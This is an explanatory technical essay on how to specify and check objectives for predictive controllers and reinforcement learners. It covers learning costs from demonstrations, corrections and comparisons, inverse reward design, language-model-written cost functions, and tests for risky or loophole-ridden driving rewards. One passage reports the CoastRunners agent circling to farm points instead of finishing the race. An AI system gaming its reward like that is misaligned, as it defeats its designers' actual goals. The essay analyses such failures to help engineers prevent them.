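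LeCun's general answer to such worries is that engineers will develop guardrails gradually, testing and correcting them as they did with jet engines. This is plausible for a robot arm whose mistakes break glasses, but less convincing for failures like the car on the slip road, which appeared only once the optimiser was strong enough.

Errors in the learned model could also make guardrails fail. The machine would apply guardrails to predicted states, so a plan could satisfy one because the model wrongly predicted that nobody would get hurt. Byrnes's objection would remain even with a perfect model. The Meta planners don't yet test either side's claim, because their objective contains a photograph and no guardrails.

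## Getting the objective from people instead of writing it by hand

Byrnes's objection applies to any cost function that a person has to write from scratch. But people who can't write a formula for a comfortable ride can often demonstrate such a ride, or at least tell a good ride from a bad one. A computer can infer an objective for a predictive controller from these demonstrations or judgments. This approach is meant to avoid the usual trial and error, which typically leads to suboptimal solutions, as Edwards (2022) notes in *Data-Driven Methods for Design of Model Predictive Controllers*.

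### Demonstrations

To demonstrate a task, a person guides a robot arm by hand or steers it remotely. *Inverse optimal control* then looks for a cost under which the demonstration is nearly the best plan. The cost is usually a weighted sum $J_\theta(\xi)=\sum_i\theta_i\phi_i(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a trajectory and each $\phi_i$ measures one feature of it, such as total effort. One common method assumes that people choose low-cost trajectories more often than high-cost ones, and picks the weights that make the demonstration most probable:

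$$P(\xi_{\text{demo}}\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(-J_\theta(\xi_{\text{demo}})\big)}{\sum_{\xi}\exp\big(-J_\theta(\xi)\big)} .$$

Many cost functions can fit the same demonstration. Suppose someone shows the cart from the first worked example how to stop at its mark by coasting for a second and then braking. If the effort weight is $w$ and the rest of the cost function is as before, this plan has a cost of $2.5+w$. The best alternative, coasting twice, has a cost of 3.75. The demonstration is therefore the best plan for every $w$ from 0 to 1.25.

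These weights lead to different behaviour in other situations. If the cart is at rest one metre short of the mark, the objective to be minimised is 3 for standing still and $1.25+2w$ for driving to the mark. At $w=0.5$, driving gives 2.25, so the cart drives to the mark. At $w=1$, driving gives 3.25, so the cart never moves.

The probability formula picks a single weight, but it may be the wrong one. Over the nine possible plans, it gives the demonstration a probability of 56% at $w=0.5$ and 60% at $w=0$. If the demonstrator's true weight was 0.5, the method would wrongly return zero, which means that effort doesn't matter to them. A second demonstration, starting from rest, would rule out weights above 0.875 but would still allow zero.

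It is also hard to tell a cost from a constraint. A robot may have kept away from a cabinet because going near it was penalized or because it was forbidden. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes estimating both at once as difficult and often ambiguous, so it uses two sets of demonstrations for each task. The method learns the cost from the first set, in which the unsafe region doesn't affect the best path. In the second, the demonstrator has to steer around the region, and the method estimates its extent, erring on the large side. The team tested the method on tabletop tasks, in simulation and on a real arm.

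This works only if the demonstrator already knows where the unsafe region is and takes care to show it. Demonstrators also pass on their own habits. The main concern about inverse learning, according to *Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020), is that it can't improve on the expert's demonstrations. For some machines, such as self-driving cars or robots with dozens of joints, demonstrations are expensive or awkward to provide.

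### Corrections

Correcting a plan takes less work than demonstrating a whole task. In *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (Barron and Zhang, 2025), a person looks at a plan and gives only a direction of change, such as "faster at this moment". The computer then works out which terms of the objective push the plan toward that change and which push against it. Barron and Zhang note that a real objective may contain dozens or even hundreds of terms.

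The term with the largest value may not be the one causing a controller's behavior, though engineers often blame it. Suppose a robot should drive at 10 m/s, and a speed term $5(v-10)^2$ penalizes deviation. A second term, $500(v-8)^2$, applies only above 8 m/s and represents an obstacle ahead. The total is lowest at 8.02 m/s, where the speed term is 19.6 and the obstacle term is only 0.2, even though the obstacle term caused the slowdown. At that speed the two terms have equal and opposite slopes, so they influence the speed equally despite their different values.

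Barron and Zhang therefore use slopes. For term $r$ at predicted step $k$, they define the *consistency score*

$$s_k^{(r)}=\big\langle a,\;-w_k^{(r)}F\,\nabla\tilde\ell_k^{(r)}\big\rangle .$$

Here $a$ is the correction, a list of zeros with a 1 for the quantity that should rise. The gradient $\nabla\tilde\ell_k^{(r)}$ gives the change in the term for a small change in each action, and $w_k^{(r)}$ is the term's weight. The matrix $F$ converts changes in the actions into changes in the whole plan. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means that reducing this term alone would move the plan in the desired direction. In the example, the speed term scores +19.8 and the obstacle term −19.8.

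Because $F$ covers the whole plan, the score can link a problem at one moment to a cost at another. In one simulation, a robot slowed down on a curved path because its sensors had apparently reported an obstacle that wasn't there. The correction was to go faster one second into the plan. The obstacle cost was zero at that point, and over the whole plan it was about a tenth of the speed cost. The scores still identified the obstacle term, which took effect almost four seconds after the corrected moment. When Barron and Zhang removed that term, the robot sped up.

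In a second simulation, the robot followed another vehicle driving at a constant speed, but for ten planning cycles it wrongly predicted that the vehicle would brake. The scores again identified the cost for following too closely, even though it stayed below 0.001 during those cycles while two other terms were ten and a hundred times as large.

A term with a low score may still be correct. If no constraint is active, the scores of all the terms sum to zero at the best plan, so whenever one term supports a correction, another must oppose it. Barron and Zhang point out that the analysis of the robot following another vehicle would have been similar if the vehicle ahead had really braked. An engineer who reduces a term's weight every time it scores low will eventually weaken a term that was preventing a collision.

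The program can use the same scores to tune the weights. It searches for weights that bring each term's score above a small positive margin, penalizing any shortfall, then makes a new plan and collects new corrections. In one test, it took 22 rounds to produce a plan that needed no more corrections. But the corrections came from written requirements, such as staying within 0.25 m/s of the desired speed, so someone still had to state the goal in numbers.

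In the last test, the robot's predictions of the vehicle ahead were right for the first second and then wrongly showed it braking. After 30 rounds of tuning, the robot kept its distance to within 15 cm, because tuning had reduced the weights on terms that used predictions more than one second ahead. These weights suit a robot whose longer-range predictions of braking are always false, but they would make it respond late when such a prediction is correct.

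Barron and Zhang report validating their method on large quantities of real-world data, but the published examples are all simulations. Their proof, which covers linear systems, shows that after an engineer raises the weight of a supporting term, some plan in the desired direction scores better than the old plan. It doesn't show that the new best plan also lies in that direction, although they have found that it does in practice.

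### Comparisons

Choosing between two runs requires even less of the person. To turn such choices into a cost, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, assume that the probability of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ depends on the difference in their costs:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(J_\theta(A)-J_\theta(B)\big)} .$$

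If $J_\theta$ is 3 for $A$ and 4 for $B$, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers $A$. The computer adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the person made. The predictive controller can then minimize $J_\theta$ directly.

The team tested this on a simulated system of three masses joined by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest. They used a hidden cost function instead of people to make the choices, so they could use the same function to measure how well each learned cost performed.

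| Comparisons used for training | Agreement on 500 test comparisons | Average true cost, relative to a controller that knows the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Weights that predicted the choices well could still produce a poor controller. Even random weights predicted 83% of the choices correctly, but the controller that used them did 83% worse than the one with the true cost. The choices were between recorded runs, whereas a controller searches for new runs and may find ones for which the learned cost is wrong. The learned weights also didn't necessarily resemble the true ones, because different weights could fit the same choices, just as many costs fitted the cart's demonstration.

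The comparison counts in the table are too low because they cover only training. For each row with training data, the team trained 20 costs from different starting points and kept the one that agreed best with the 500 test comparisons, so the result for "20 comparisons" depended on 520.

A second test shows what happens when the person comparing runs ignores force. This time the hidden rule ranked runs only by how fast they settled, and the team removed the limits on force. With 1,000 comparisons, the masses settled in a median of 5 steps, compared with 10 for random weights. But the average peak force was 6.38, about twelve times as high as with random weights. When the rule broke ties in favor of lower force, the peak force fell to 2.38 and settling took 8 steps. With only 20 comparisons under that rule, the masses took 16 steps to settle, longer than with random weights.

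Zhu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by letting an algorithm choose which runs to show a person. The algorithm proposes settings for the controller, including weights, horizon and sampling time. The person watches the run and compares it with the best one so far. The algorithm then fits a smooth function that ranks the settings as the person did. It chooses the next settings based on how well the function predicts they will do, plus a bonus for being far from any already tried.

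In each of two simulated case studies, the process took 50 runs and 49 comparisons, with the paper's first author as the judge. One study tuned three settings for a chemical reactor that had to reach a new concentration within two days. The comparisons worked about as well as an automatic search with a written score, but the team had needed several attempts to write that score. The other study tuned five settings for a car that had to overtake a slower one smoothly and at a safe distance. The team never found a written score that worked for this task, which is good evidence that comparing runs can be easier than writing a score.

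It is weaker evidence about safety. The judge saw only one traffic situation, in which the slower car kept a constant speed. The chosen controller also took up to 80.8 of the 85 milliseconds available to compute an action, a thin margin for a car. Some of the 50 settings may be unstable, which is harmless in simulation but not on a road. *C-GLISp* (2021), a later version of the method, also asks the person whether each run was feasible and satisfactory, which helps because the better of two runs can still be unacceptable.

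### The written cost as evidence

Inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a hand-written objective as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the objective works well in the situations the designer had in mind but may be uninformative in others.

The method begins with a set of candidates for the cost that the designer really intended. For each candidate $\theta$, it calculates how likely a designer with that intention would be to write the cost $\tilde\theta$ that they did write:

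$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(-\beta\,C_\theta(\tilde\theta)\big)}{\sum_{\theta'}\exp\big(-\beta\,C_\theta(\theta')\big)} .$$

To find $C_\theta(\tilde\theta)$, the computer plans with the written cost in the designer's own environment and scores the resulting behaviour with the candidate $\theta$. The sum covers every cost $\theta'$ that the designer could have written, and $\beta$ expresses how well the designer chooses among them. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the candidates.

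Suppose a designer's robot has to cross a park, either on 6 squares of dirt path or by a shortcut across 4 squares of grass. The designer writes a cost of 1 for dirt and 3 for grass, so the robot takes the path. The designer never thinks of lava, so its cost is 0 by default. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that there are only three candidates, equally likely at first, and that $\beta=1$. Finally, suppose the designer might have written only one other cost, which would have sent the robot over the grass.

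| Intended cost per square (dirt, grass, lava) | True cost of path and of shortcut | Chance of writing this cost | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 6 and 12 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 1, 3, 50 | 6 and 12 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 and 4 | 12% | 6% |

The written cost is good evidence that the designer wants the robot to stay off the grass, but not of how the designer wants it to treat lava. The first two candidates lead to the same behaviour in a park without lava.

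Now the robot reaches a point where the short route crosses 2 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, and the detour crosses 8 squares of dirt. By the written cost, the short route costs 2 and the detour 8, so an ordinary planner drives into the lava. The cautious planner compares each route's highest cost among the candidates, which is 102 for the short route and 8 for the detour, so it takes the detour. It can still rely on the designer's written costs for dirt and grass.

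The planner has to consider the worst case because averaging can make a dangerous route look acceptable. If the second candidate had a probability of only 5%, the short route would have an average cost of 7, and a planner using that average would take it and drive the robot into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor values per square, and the designer's reward was a formula fitted to examples of the familiar terrains. The cautious planner avoided the lava far more reliably than a literal planner, which optimized the designer's reward as given. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal planner did worse because the classifier was fairly likely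 to label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious planner did worse because the true reward, and the uncertainty about it, were harder to infer from labels than from raw sensor values.

The method has several limits, most of which the team acknowledges. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that would be good to reach. The candidate costs must include one close to the true cost, and all of them were weighted sums. Comparing them requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in a complicated environment. The worst case also depends on which behaviour the planner treats as neutral. Using the average behaviour on the designer's map worked best in these tests, but the test maps were similar to that one.

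No human designers took part. The formula also assumes that designers make mistakes independently, but real designers may all overlook the same thing. The method also needs to know which situations the designer had in mind. If the robot is told that the designer considered lava, it will treat the zero for lava as intended.

### Instructions in words

A user can also describe the task in ordinary language and let a language model write the objective. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), a team at Google DeepMind had GPT-4 expand the instruction into a detailed description of the motion, then write code that set the weights and target values for a fixed set of reward terms. A predictive controller then optimised the weighted sum of those terms.

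The team tested the system on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. For each task, GPT-4 produced ten answers and the controller ran each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model combined ready-made movements. Without the intermediate description, the model often left out a necessary term. When asked to open a drawer, for example, it included a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

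The robot succeeded if it achieved the stated result. For lifting, it had to keep the object above 40 cm for one second, so it would have passed even if it crushed the object on the way up. On the real arm, the controller tended to find movements too violent for the hardware, so the team added a hand-written term for steadiness. The user checked everything else by watching the robot and giving further instructions. Teaching the four-legged robot to moonwalk took four instructions.

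Later systems differ in how much they let the language model change. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), the model may adjust only the weights and constraints on a list and is instructed not to invent new ones. This prevents nonsense terms, but the model can still loosen a limit if it misunderstands a request. Rickenbach and colleagues object to letting language models write cost functions, because the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on examples written by experts, and there is no principled check before the robot moves. In their system, the model only splits the command into smaller tasks and turns the task descriptions into lists of numbers. A separately trained function then computes the weights from those numbers.

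They also added a test meant to reject tasks too different from the demonstrated ones. It approximates the new task's description by a weighted combination of the old descriptions and rejects the task if the weights are too large. But as printed, the formula produces weights near zero for a description that has nothing in common with the examples, so such a task would pass.

Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), in *CoRAL*, give the model more freedom. It can write any cost terms it likes for an MPPI controller, such as this one for pushing an object:

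$$J=\sum_{t}\Big[w_d\,\lVert p_{\text{target}}-p_{\text{obj}}(t)\rVert^2+w_c\,\mathbb{I}\{\text{no contact at }t\}+w_u\,\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Big].$$

The middle term adds $w_c$ whenever the robot isn't touching the object. After several failed attempts, the model uses the log to choose whether to change the cost or the estimates of mass and friction. This requires distinguishing a wrong objective from a wrong physical model, which is hard even for an engineer. The team reports success rates more than 50% higher on average than those of other systems on unfamiliar tasks that require contact.

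The example cost function rewards contact but doesn't penalize pressing too hard. For safety, Cicek and colleagues rely on a separate controller that runs a thousand times a second and makes the joints yield under force. This controller protects against hard impacts but can't distinguish an egg from a chopping board. The system also saves the cost function from every successful run and reuses it for similar tasks, so a cost function that succeeded with rough handling may later be applied to a fragile object.

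Evidence from related systems suggests that language models tend to neglect safety unless someone builds it in. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had models write complete control programs instead of cost functions. Each task specified an obstacle that the robot must not touch, but in most cases the robot hit it. The models didn't plan a route that kept clear of the obstacle, and they no longer took it into account when the robot made contact with the target object. With added tools for handling obstacles, GPT-6 Astra completed 81.2% of tasks and avoided collisions in 91.9%. This is a large improvement, but the robot still hit something in about one run in twelve, which is too often for it to work among people.

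In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026), a language model plans the steps. Conventional software then checks the trajectories for reachability and collisions, and only those that pass go to the arm. On a real robot, this succeeded in up to 80% of attempts to pour and 90% of attempts to grasp and place an object. The collision check depends on the cameras finding every obstacle, and it can't detect that the robot is about to pour into the wrong cup.

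In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a language model turned missions into specifications for a tool that generates controllers. The tool produced a workable controller for 91.4% of missions, but for only 87.9% of missions did the controller do what the instruction asked, as judged by scripts and manual inspection. About one workable controller in 26 therefore carried out the wrong mission. Finding these errors requires comparing the result with the original instruction, because a check that the controller can run would not reveal them.

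### Dangers that nobody shows

In all these methods, a person still decides what to demonstrate, correct, compare or describe, and rare dangers seldom come up. Suppose a child dashes in front of the robot in one of every thousand runs. Someone who watches 50 runs, as in the tuning of the overtaking car, has a 5% chance of seeing this. Otherwise, the learned cost depends entirely on how the robot behaves when no child is there.

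A designer who has thought of the child can stage the event with a dummy and ask people to judge the result. Writing a minimum distance as a constraint is safer, because a few comparisons may not produce a large enough weight. Krupa and colleagues' controller minimizes the learned cost subject to constraints that an engineer writes separately. With safety handled by those constraints, comparisons can settle comfort and style, for which everyday runs provide plenty of evidence.

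Of these methods, only inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about a danger nobody mentioned, and only if the danger looks unfamiliar. A robot using it would go around lava that was absent from the designer's tests, but the method wouldn't make it slow down beside a parked van that hides a child if those tests included plenty of parked vans.

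## Checking an objective before the controller is trusted with it

An engineer can find some faults in an objective before running any controller. The engineer writes down a few example runs that people would rank without hesitation, calculates the objective's value for each, and checks whether those values put the runs in the same order. This takes only arithmetic, without a solver or a trained network.

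### Ranking a few runs by hand

Suppose the room-crossing robot from earlier receives a penalty of 1 per second and 20 for contact, and a run ends after 60 s at the latest. Staying parked then gives a total penalty of 60.

| Run | Cost | Rank by cost | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 10 s, no contact | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the 14 s detour, no contact | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Stays parked | 60 | 4 | 3 |
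| Crosses in 10 s and hits someone | 30 | 3 | 4 |

Under this objective, hitting someone scores better than staying parked unless the penalty for contact exceeds 50. A penalty of 20 seemed more than enough earlier because the only alternative to contact was a short detour.

The runs don't have to be realistic in every detail, because the engineer needs only the quantities that the objective measures. The list should include a run in which the controller does nothing, since that is nearly always possible, and at least one run that ends badly. It should leave out pairs of runs that are almost equally good, since a disagreement about those reveals little. If the objective ranks a clearly worse run above a better one, it has a fault, but a correct ranking is evidence only about the runs on the list.

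For a predictive controller, the sum is worth doing over both the whole task and the horizon. If this robot looks 14 s ahead, staying parked adds only 14 to the cost of a plan, while a contact adds 30, so the robot stays parked. The short horizon hides the fault, and the robot may behave well for months until someone installs a faster computer and extends the horizon to 60 s. Staying parked then adds 60, which is more than the cost of a contact.

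### Nine rewards for driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied this test to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, examined ten closely, and developed eight checks. A reward that fails any of four checks is faulty because it ranks runs wrongly, accepts too much risk, rewards hints as if they were goals, or contains a loophole. The other four checks only give warnings, about missing terms, terms that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

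The ranking test compared driving well until a crash halfway with never leaving the parking space. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, so the test covered the other nine. The scores are rewards, so higher is better.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
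| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, reward based on distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, reward based on speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, reward for matching a set speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, two-level planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine rewards score the crash above staying parked. In most of them, the collision penalty is small compared with the reward the car collects on the way. The reward based on distance gives 1 per metre, so driving half of a 1 km route adds 500, while destroying the car subtracts 0.00002 and leaving the lane subtracts 2. The two-level planner's reward subtracts about 17 for every second the car stays parked, because it is not driving at the desired speed. At the roundabout, the collision penalty was 10, and it would have to exceed 661 for the crash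 to score below staying parked.

A car with one of these rewards wouldn't seek out collisions, because safe arrival scores highest under all nine. But the fault matters when the car might not arrive safely, since it would set off even if it were sure to crash halfway.

The numbers are estimates, because Knox and colleagues assumed flawless driving up to the crash and a route of 1 km when they didn't know the length. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training. For the first task, their article prints a crash value of −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which fits the later results calculated from that value. They expect other reasonable assumptions to leave the pattern unchanged, and this seems right. The reward based on speed, for instance, would rank the crash below parking only on routes shorter than about 60 m. As the team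 points out, the racing game was never meant for real roads, so its result shouldn't be treated as anyone's safety failure.

### How much risk an objective accepts

An objective can rank every certain outcome correctly and still take terrible risks. To find out, compare a safe default with a gamble. Let $q$ be the probability that the risky action fails. The objective rates the two as equally good when

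$$J_{\text{safe}}=(1-q)\,J_{\text{success}}+q\,J_{\text{failure}},$$

and solving for $q$ gives the *indifference point*:

$$q^*=\frac{J_{\text{safe}}-J_{\text{success}}}{J_{\text{failure}}-J_{\text{success}}}.$$

The objective favours the gamble over the safe default only when the probability of failure is below $q^*$. For the room-crossing robot, crossing without contact has a cost of 10, staying parked has a cost of 60, and a contact adds $C$, so $q^*=50/C$.

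| Contact penalty $C$ | Accepted chance of contact per crossing | Contacts at that risk with 20 crossings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | One a day |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | One every 100 days |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One every 14 years |

This figure is the risk up to which moving scores better than staying parked. The robot may run less risk, because it takes a safer route if that adds little to the objective. The figure also depends on the horizon. With 14 s of prediction, staying parked adds 14 to the objective and the indifference point falls to $4/C$, so at $C=1{,}000$ the limit is 0.4% instead of 5%. Changing the horizon or the time limit therefore changes the accepted risk even if the weights stay the same.

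Another way to check whether the costs make sense is to convert them into money, and Knox and colleagues suggest writing driving rewards in a currency from the start. If the robot's time is worth \$36 an hour, each second is worth one cent. A penalty of 1,000 for contact with a person is then equivalent to \$10, and a penalty of 5,000,000 to \$50,000. Public agencies already use such prices for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million in 2020.

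The two driving rewards that passed the ranking test did badly here. The one for driving through a crowd accepts a 3.8% chance of crashing on a 40 m trip, and the one for the junction accepts 16.5% on a 20 m turn. To compare these with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distance per collision:

$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{1-q^*}{q^*}+\tfrac12\right)\times\text{length of the trip in km}.$$

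The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the half accounts for the part of the last trip completed before the crash. The results are 1.02 km and 0.11 km per crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the team estimates a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver does.

The comparison is rough because the human figures cover only police-recorded collisions, and the team estimated the drunk teenager's rate by multiplying a sober teenager's by 37. The strictest reward's result also depends on how long the parked car keeps losing points, which the team assumed to be 120 s. With 60 s, the accepted risk falls to 1.2% and the distance per collision rises to 3.2 km, but the car would still crash several hundred times as often as the drunk teenager.

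Researchers have a practical reason for using small collision penalties. If the penalty is too large, a learning algorithm that still drives badly may learn not to drive, because that scores better than driving badly, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a reasonably good driver. Alternatively, the designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it in steps to its true value, which defines the task throughout.

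This objection is weaker in predictive control, because the controller doesn't have to crash to learn. If it stays parked when the penalty is set correctly, either the risk is too high or the model overestimates it, and lowering the penalty won't fix either problem.

Very large penalties cause a different problem for a sampling controller. Suppose it estimates a route's average cost from 1,000 simulated outcomes, and the true chance of contact is 1 in 100,000. In 99% of these estimates, no outcome includes contact, so the penalty has no effect. In the other 1%, at least one does, which adds 5,000 or more to the average, and the robot does not move. For risks this small, a minimum-distance constraint works better, and the indifference point is more useful as a check than as a way to choose $C$.

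### Hints, gaps, double counting and loops

A *shaping* term rewards behaviour that usually helps achieve the goal, such as staying in the middle of the lane, rather than the goal itself. Of the 19 driving publications, 13 clearly used shaping. Examples include penalties for changing lanes or having the turn signal on, and rewards for overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the goal. Only one discussed the harm shaping can do, reporting that its racing car kept to the centre of the track even where that was slow.

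*Potential-based shaping* is one way to add hints safely. The designer gives every state a score $\psi(x)$ and adds only the change in that score to the reward, $\gamma\,\psi(x_{i+1})-\psi(x_i)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that, over an infinite future, this preserves the ranking of all behaviours that share the same starting conditions, because the intermediate scores cancel and the remaining term depends only on the start.

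A predictive controller doesn't get this guarantee, because it plans over a finite horizon. Without discounting, the hints over a horizon of $N$ steps add up to $\psi(x_N)-\psi(x_0)$. Every plan has the same $\psi(x_0)$, but $\psi(x_N)$ depends on where the plan ends, so the hint acts as a terminal cost. This may help a controller with a short horizon, but the engineer has to check the hint as a terminal cost rather than assume it is harmless.

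When an objective lacks a term for some quantity, changes in that quantity don't count toward the score, as with a drag score that ignores lift. Knox and colleagues' list for driving can serve as a starting point for finding missing terms. It includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. For each item, the engineer asks what the controller would make worse if the objective left that item out.

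Double counting is harder to notice. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair bills, both count a dented bumper. Deleting the collision term would leave out injuries, and deleting the repair term would leave out worn brakes. It is cleaner to split the collision term into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, then drop damage to the car because the repair term already covers it.

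The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for completing it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learning system trained with the score as its reward. According to the copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, the team had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) uses the case to illustrate reward shaping that changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

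An engineer can look for such loops on paper by choosing a manoeuvre that brings the machine back to its starting state and adding up its cost. If the total is negative, repeating the manoeuvre lowers the cost without limit. Suppose the room-crossing robot's cost falls by 3 for each metre it moves towards the door, rises by 1 per second, and doesn't change for moving away. Stepping a metre back and a metre forward at 1 m/s takes two seconds and has a total cost of $2-3=-1$, so the robot can keep lowering its cost by pacing back and forth. If the cost also rises by 3 for each metre the robot moves away from the door, the total becomes 2, and repeating the manoeuvre no longer lowers the cost.

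Some loopholes don't involve loops, and some appear only when the controller runs. When a robot does something odd, Knox and colleagues recommend changing the recorded run as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original scores better, the objective encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, probably because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. Subtler loopholes could easily survive that process.

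Later work suggests that practice has changed slowly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the driving papers it covered added their reward terms together, with no way to give safety priority over progress. Several left out comfort. Speed terms also rewarded the car even when it drove away from its destination. The review recommends *rulebooks*, which rank rules by priority so that no amount of progress can make up for breaking a safety rule. This resembles replacing a weight with a constraint, and someone still has to write the rules and rank them.

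Abouelazm and colleagues found no complete method for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand in a domain as complicated as driving. That criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, which could be anywhere, but less fair for the ranking test and the indifference point, which take an afternoon.

### A number for agreement

With more than a handful of runs, it helps to summarise how well the two orders agree. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* does this with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of runs, the objective ranks the same set, and the computer compares the two rankings pair by pair:

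$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the objective's ranking and the person's, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the objective's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the paper's example, a drive earns 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so it earns 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6=0.67$.

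The coefficient looks good even though the one wrongly ordered pair could lead to a death, because it counts all pairs equally. An engineer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score. The score also depends on which runs are compared. Without the gamble, the three remaining options give a perfect score of 1, even though any crash risk up to 17% is still acceptable under the reward.

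Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tried the coefficient in a small grid world where a simulated creature has to eat and drink. In each round they chose between two rewards, and the team checked which one trained the better behaviour. When they saw only the rewards, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. They chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added.

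The improvement is large for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human errors and took the participants no time to make. In this grid world, 12 runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but a robot in a busy building would surely need more than 12.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards to learning them. If a computer adjusts an objective to raise the coefficient on certain pairs, the engineer can no longer use those pairs to test the objective and needs others that the computer has never used.

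### Searching for the scene that exposes a fault

All these checks depend on someone thinking of the right runs. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a computer propose the situations instead. Their method extends inverse reward design to repeated rounds of revision. It keeps a collection of candidate rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. For each possible new scene, it calculates how much the designer's answer there would be expected to reduce the uncertainty:

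$$f(M)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(w\mid\text{the designer's reward for scene }M)\big],$$

where $w$ stands for the true weights and $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The designer sees the scene with the highest value, watches what the current reward does there, and revises it.

In the park with grass and lava, two candidate objectives had a probability of 47% each after the designer's first attempt, and they differed only in the cost of lava. The third, which gave grass the same cost as dirt, had 6%. A second map with only dirt and grass can at best separate the third candidate from the other two, which gives 0.33 bits of information. A map where the short route crosses lava separates the candidate that avoids lava from the two that don't, which gives 1.0 bits. The computer therefore proposes the lava map, and the designer notices the missing cost before the robot does any damage.

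He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to move to the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than picking scenes at random or picking the most crowded ones. The revealing scenes were often not crowded. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to write rewards over four rounds. They judged the results with seven tests that were not part of the reward, such as whether the car collided, left the road or stopped. The experts' rewards produced the fewest failures in new scenes when the computer had chosen the earlier scenes by information.

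Some of the scenes that the experts rated worst passed all seven tests. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which no test for collisions can detect. The tests also fail to detect tailgating.

The method suits predictive control, which needs no retraining for a new reward, but testing 500 candidates in 100 scenes still requires solving 50,000 planning problems per round. It also comes with no guarantee, and it will miss any hazard that nobody has put into the simulator, such as lava or a child behind a parked van.

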